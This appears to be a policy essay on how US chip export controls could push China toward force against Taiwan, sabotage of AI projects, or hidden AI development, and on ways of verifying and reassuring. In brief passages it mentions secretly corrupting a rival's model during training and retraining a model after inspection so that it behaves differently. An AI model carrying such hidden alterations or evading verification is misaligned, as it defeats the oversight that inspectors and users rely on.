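Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, consider it debatable whether Xi believes that human-level AI is close. They observe that China seems to focus on using AI in areas such as robotics, and that Beijing may regard much of the American talk as hype. But they warn that rapid progress in American laboratories and the rhetoric in Washington could change Beijing's mind.

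Beijing's obstruction of H200 sales is some evidence that it does not yet feel this kind of urgency. A government that expected to lose its independence within a few years for lack of chips would probably not turn good ones away. But Chinese officials may pay little attention to the difference between a company's lead and a government's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the work of Google DeepMind, whose program beat the best human Go players, as an extension of American state power.

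### Whether the gap would be permanent

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that American laboratories' sixteenfold lead in computing should alone put them about 13 months ahead of Chinese developers. The institute also estimates that Chinese developers make up about half of that time through distillation.

Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing needed for the previous one. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling adds a little over three months to the gap. If new controls cut China's computing in half, the part of the gap due to computing would grow from about 13 months to 16. If they left the United States with 50 times as much computing as China, it would grow to about 18 months.

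On these figures, restrictions delay the target but do not stop it. The gap would widen further only while the ratio between the two countries' computing kept rising, and it could narrow once Chinese factories improved.

But the same gap in months can become more important. Suppose that once a country's AI systems reach a certain level, they take over so much research that progress becomes twice as fast. If the United States reached that level 13 months before China, it would make as much progress in those months as it previously would have made in 26, before China's research also sped up. Leaders who expected this would worry about a lead that once seemed tolerable.

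Chinese developers may also find it harder to learn from American models. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence shows that its new protections have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States at all.

"Permanent" is therefore probably too strong, but Powell's condition for preventive war doesn't require permanence. A cutoff that took effect while AI was advancing unusually fast would come closest to meeting that condition.

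### What force against Taiwan could achieve

Taiwan is the most obvious target for force because TSMC makes nearly all of the most powerful AI chips there. Analysts have long called Taiwan's chip industry its "silicon shield", on the theory that China would not risk destroying factories it needed. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that export controls weaken this protection. As Washington cuts China off from more of Taiwan's best chips, China would lose less from a war that stopped production, while the United States would still lose its main source of those chips. Beijing might then see an attack as a way to both take the island and slow American AI.

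Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also argue that China has a reason to act before the United States becomes less dependent on Taiwan's chips. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona and has committed more than $100 billion to expanding there. But many of those chips still have to go back to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit. In their view, the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. After that, China would gain less by cutting off the supply. Xi has also ordered his armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027.

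Powers-Riggs and Bresnick present this as an additional incentive and expect politics to remain the main influence on Beijing's decisions about Taiwan. They cite no Chinese official who has argued for attacking the island to slow American AI. They list good reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy and doubts about his army's readiness after corruption scandals.

#### Seizing the factories

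*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that China could not use TSMC's factories if it captured them. The most advanced production lines need ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which depend on German lasers and optics. These lines also need chemicals from Japan and design software mostly from American companies. Any of these suppliers could stop serving a captured factory, and ASML and TSMC have reportedly prepared a way to disable the machines remotely.

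Pham and Scholten call this network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation of interlocked shields. Their research suggests that trade still discourages military conflict, but that the kind of goods traded matters more than the amount. Russia could redirect its oil exports after it invaded Ukraine, while no other company can currently supply what ASML supplies.

If China invaded Taiwan to acquire a chip industry, it would have to replace many foreign suppliers before it could run the factories at full capacity. This is a strong argument against invading for that purpose, although China might eventually learn something from captured equipment and engineers.

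#### Disabling them

An attack meant to deny chips to the United States would be much easier. China could stop production without foreign help, through a blockade or missile strikes on the electricity supply. The remote shutdown system would even help an attacker with this aim, because it would disable the factories without any strikes on them.

It is less clear how much China would gain. The United States would lose new chips but keep the ones it had. The main American providers own the equivalent of about 16 million H100s, and China has about 3.6 million, not counting those it rents abroad. If the United States received no new chips at all and China added 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, Huawei's expected output for 2026, China would need about 14 years to catch up. If that output doubled every year, China would catch up during the fourth year.

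Even the slower estimate is too favorable to China. Much of Huawei's output uses foreign memory that a war would probably cut off, and Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona plants could replace part of the supply the United States would lose. Disabling Taiwan's factories would slow American progress considerably, but the United States would still be ahead in computing for years and would be at war with China. An attack would make more sense if the Chinese government wanted to delay a breakthrough it thought was imminent, or had already decided to invade for political reasons.

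#### How controls affect restraint

Pham and Scholten agree with Powers-Riggs and Bresnick that export controls can weaken deterrence, because a threat to cut off supplies in wartime has less force if China has already had to replace them in peacetime. They recommend narrower controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them, so that China keeps something to lose. Mayer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about sanctions on Russia.

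This advice depends on when war is most likely. Pham and Scholten assume that the risk of war is spread fairly evenly over the short and long term, and concede that someone who expected a crisis soon might prefer the technological edge that controls provide now. They also note that the United States has applied its controls too inconsistently to get the full benefit of the delay.

New American chip factories reduce what China could gain by disabling Taiwan's, but Pham and Scholten fear that they would also make the United States less willing to defend the island. They support the Arizona plants as insurance, as long as the United States doesn't try to bring the whole supply chain home. While the plants are being built, the United States is not yet fully insured, but its reliance on Taiwan is no longer indefinite, and Beijing can see roughly when construction will finish.

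### How chips differ from oil

Japan attacked in 1941 while it still had enough oil to fight and could seize more. A cutoff of advanced chips would put China in a different position in most respects:

| | Oil for Japan in 1941 | Advanced chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| **Stock** | One to two years' supply | Millions of chips already in use |
| **Decay** | Gone once burned | Chips work for years but fall behind newer ones |
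| **Seizability** | Oilfields that Japan could capture and use | Factories that depend on foreign suppliers |
| **Substitutes** | Some synthetic fuel and no other large seller | Weaker domestic chips, smuggling and better algorithms |
| **Sender's own supply** | Secure at home | Mostly from Taiwan |

The difference in decay mainly affects how long a state can wait before acting. A navy cut off from fuel can't fight once its reserve runs out, but a data centre cut off from new chips can do the same work next year as this year. If China had a quarter as much computing as America and American computing doubled every year, China would have a sixteenth as much after two years, but it could still run every system it already had. Its leaders would face a relative decline with no obvious deadline, which would give them more time to negotiate or find substitutes.

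Most weapons also need only a modest number of chips, often older ones, so a cutoff would not quickly weaken China's existing forces as an oil shortage would have immobilised Japan's fleet. It would affect China's military mainly by preventing it from developing some AI systems.

China's substitutes are better than Japan's were, and they are improving. Japan made synthetic fuel equal to less than a tenth of its annual fuel consumption and had no prospect of replacing imports soon. China's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, but its leaders can reasonably expect to depend less on the United States in ten years, which gives them a reason to wait rather than use force.

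Limits on chips could be more dangerous than limits on oil mainly because the target could cut off the sender's own supply. China could stop most of the American supply of advanced chips by attacking Taiwan, which it already claims and which is about 100 miles from its coast, whereas Japan could not reduce American oil production by attacking the Dutch East Indies. An attack to seize the missing input, like Japan's, is less likely to work for chips.

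### Threats to sabotage AI projects

A state that feared a rival's AI project could also attack it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and a colleague, proposes that states use this possibility to deter each other, an arrangement it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If a state seemed close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would threaten to disable the project. Each state would expect this and hold back.

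*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate. A state might begin with cyberattacks or secretly corrupt a rival's model during training, and in extreme cases it might destroy data centres or the supply of chips. The arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to damage it.

Critics doubt both conditions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than supporters of the idea acknowledge. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether great powers could recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it. Unlike a nuclear test, which is unmistakable, a new model may look much like the previous one until someone tests it thoroughly. A state that overestimates its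 rival's progress could attack a project that posed no threat, as in Debs and Monteiro's model of secret arming.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that sabotage might not slow a rival much. If, as estimated above, a doubling of computing is worth about three months of progress, destroying half of a rival's AI computing would set it back by about three months. The attacker might need to strike several times a year, risking war each time. Attacking a crucial training run or killing key researchers could do more damage, but would also be more provocative.

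*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that this kind of deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. Someone unaware of the threat may cross a line without knowing it. Better hardware and algorithms would make any such arrangement temporary, since a rival would need fewer and smaller sites to do the same work. The paper acknowledges that an unrestrained race would raise the risk of escalation too.

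Supporters reply that the alternative is worse. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* rejects RAND researchers' charge that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". It argues that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, and that threatening to stop it is proportionate self-defence. This is a fair answer to the moral objection, but it doesn't help a government tell whether a rival is making such a bid.

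Limits on computing would make the arrangement less balanced, because the United States would have more large data centres for China to attack than China would have for the United States to threaten in return. A China already cut off from American chips would also have less to lose from further economic punishment. But it would find damaged equipment harder to replace, which could make it more cautious about starting an exchange of sabotage.

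*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests making American AI development resilient enough to survive an attack. An adversary that expected sabotage to achieve little would have less reason to try it. But resilience may do little to calm an adversary that fears what the United States will do with AI. If sabotage stopped working, such an adversary might turn to something more violent.

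### Whether a rival could be reassured

A sender could instead try to reduce the fear that makes force attractive. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that rivals are unlikely to be certain of this threat, so partly reassuring them could be enough.

Suppose that Chinese leaders see a 40 per cent chance that AI could give any country a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use that advantage to destroy their government. Multiplying these gives a 10 per cent chance of this outcome. If the leaders would risk a preventive war only when that chance was above 8 per cent, reassurance that halved the last figure would prevent war by lowering the chance to 5 per cent. If they were certain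 that the United States would get a decisive advantage, the same reassurance would lower the chance only from 50 to 25 per cent, still above their threshold for war.

Promises alone would probably not reassure rivals, because an aggressive government would make the same promises while it waited for its advantage. Spending money to prove good intentions would also be unconvincing, because an aggressive government that valued dominance at $10 trillion would spend $100 billion to avoid a preventive war. Intentions can also change, particularly after an election or once a government discovers how much power it has.

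Patell and Guest see more promise in losses that depend on what the United States does later. It could, for example, hand over assets that it would get back only if it kept its word. But the loss would have to outweigh the gains from dominance, and no country has tried such an arrangement on anything like this scale. The United States could also try to build AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would find it very hard to check whether they had.

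Restrictions complicate this reassurance because American officials and companies rarely say when the restrictions would end. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they can develop AI more carefully. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Beijing could reasonably conclude that no concession would end the restrictions.

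Beijing and Washington have shown, however, that they can trade small concessions repeatedly, which is roughly the approach that follows from Powell's model when one side is gradually losing power. Their 2025 truce exchanged mineral exports for limits on American controls, and both governments have since extended parts of it. These deals cover trade for months at a time, and neither side has promised anything about how it would use advanced AI.

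American developers might also slow down for their own reasons. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on their models' capabilities and cross each limit only when they can monitor their systems well enough. ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown would shrink the United States' lead less than many people expect, because Chinese developers would have less new American work to learn from. If this is right, Washington could offer China some reassurance without giving up its lead.

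The measure OpenAI proposed would be hard to use in an agreement between governments. It is based on loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan notes that the measure leaves out the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A foreign government would also have to trust the developer's figures or get access to the model.

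### What a hidden project would reveal

A state that could neither win by force nor trust a bargain might develop advanced AI in secret. The project would need electricity, chips, buildings and skilled people, any of which could reveal it.

The amount of electricity depends mainly on how much computing the project needs. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in typical AI training, and developers usually achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts. These assumptions give the following rough figures for one training run:

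| Size of run | Time taken | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 90 days | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ operations | One year | 8,000 | 11 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | 90 days | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |

A new site that drew 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes use, would need visible power lines and cooling equipment, so satellites could probably find it. If efficiency improved tenfold, the same project would need only 4.5 megawatts, which a mid-sized factory can use, and it would look much like ordinary industry.

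Anthropic's figures suggest that this problem is already serious. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, opens with the concern that many proposed international agreements depend on monitoring large clusters, while most of Anthropic's models need fewer than 10²⁶ operations. One commenter points out that Anthropic said "most", so its strongest models may have used more. The commenter guesses that one of them took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that a developer with the latest methods would still need about 10²⁶ to match it. Even if that is right, 32,000 chips is not many for a large country. McCandlish says that since June Anthropic has recommended applying American rules to large developers' models that use at least 10²⁵ operations.

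However, researchers need computing for the experiments that lead up to training a model as well as for the training itself, and a government that wanted to use the model widely would need many more chips to run it. A small hidden project could copy the leaders' recent achievements but would struggle to overtake them. Such a project would worry a sender most if a fairly old capability, such as carrying out damaging cyberattacks, were dangerous enough on its own.

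#### Satellite images

Satellites can show a data centre under construction, and heat from its cooling system can suggest how heavily it is being used, but neither reveals what the chips are calculating. A run that needed 32,000 H100s would take up less than 1 per cent of the computing within China's borders, so the government could hide the work in an ordinary commercial data centre without putting up a new building.

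Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in this respect, since enriching uranium to weapons grade has few civilian uses.

#### Chip records

Foreign suppliers' records have been one of the best sources on Chinese computing. Nvidia knows roughly how many chips it has sold and to whom, and investigators can check this against customs data and visits to customers' sites, as they did with Megaspeed. When Huawei sells chips to a Chinese data centre, all the records stay in China.

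Outsiders then have to estimate production from the number of chipmaking machines, the supply of memory and the share of chips that work. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output by American officials and Epoch AI differ by at least 600,000 chips, perhaps partly because they count different chips. A hidden project would need far fewer chips than that difference.

Suppose suppliers' records, satellite images and people each give a sender an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a project. Together they give it a 49 per cent chance, which drops to 36 per cent without the suppliers' records. In the earlier example, a target that had already suffered half of the sender's possible punishment gained from hiding whenever the chance of detection was below 40 per cent. Losing the suppliers' records could therefore be enough to make hiding worthwhile for that target.

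#### Staff

People may be the hardest part of a project to hide. Leading AI researchers publish papers, attend conferences and know each other, so colleagues may notice if several of them suddenly go quiet. A project also needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Vetrov exposed the Soviet technology programme from inside, and Reuters discovered the lithography machine in Shenzhen even though some of the engineers working on it used false names.

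This evidence is encouraging for investigators, but it is biased because it excludes projects that were never exposed. Researchers may also stop publishing for commercial reasons. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models private for months, so secrecy at a laboratory is weak evidence of a government programme.

#### Verification by agreement

Inspections could fill some of these gaps if the restricted state accepted them. Patell and Guest, drawing on a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, write that a state would have to prove two things: that the AI systems its rivals know about lack dangerous capabilities, and that it has no powerful systems they don't know about. Proving the second might require letting rivals track most of the country's large concentrations of computing, which would be quite invasive.

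The technology for checking known systems is also at an early stage. Engineers have proposed chips that could enforce limits on what a system does, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that these could take several years to develop. After inspectors approved a model, its owner could cheaply retrain it to behave differently.

A cutoff makes this kind of verification harder. A sender that sells chips can require verification mechanisms in them, inspect the buyers and threaten to stop supplying anyone who cheats. Once the target uses only its own chips, the sender has to persuade it to install the mechanisms.

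Whether Beijing would want to hide its best AI depends partly on the threats it faces. Chinese companies earn money and attract users by releasing their models, and ChinaTalk cites evidence that they tend to do so quickly. A military project would have more reason for secrecy, especially if the United States threatened to sabotage any project that came too close to matching its own. Iran kept its main enrichment plants open to inspectors through seven years of renewed American sanctions, but closed its bombed nuclear sites to them after the attacks of 2025. Beijing might likewise tolerate foreign scrutiny of its data centres under export controls, but it would have good reason to end that access if it thought the information would help someone choose targets.
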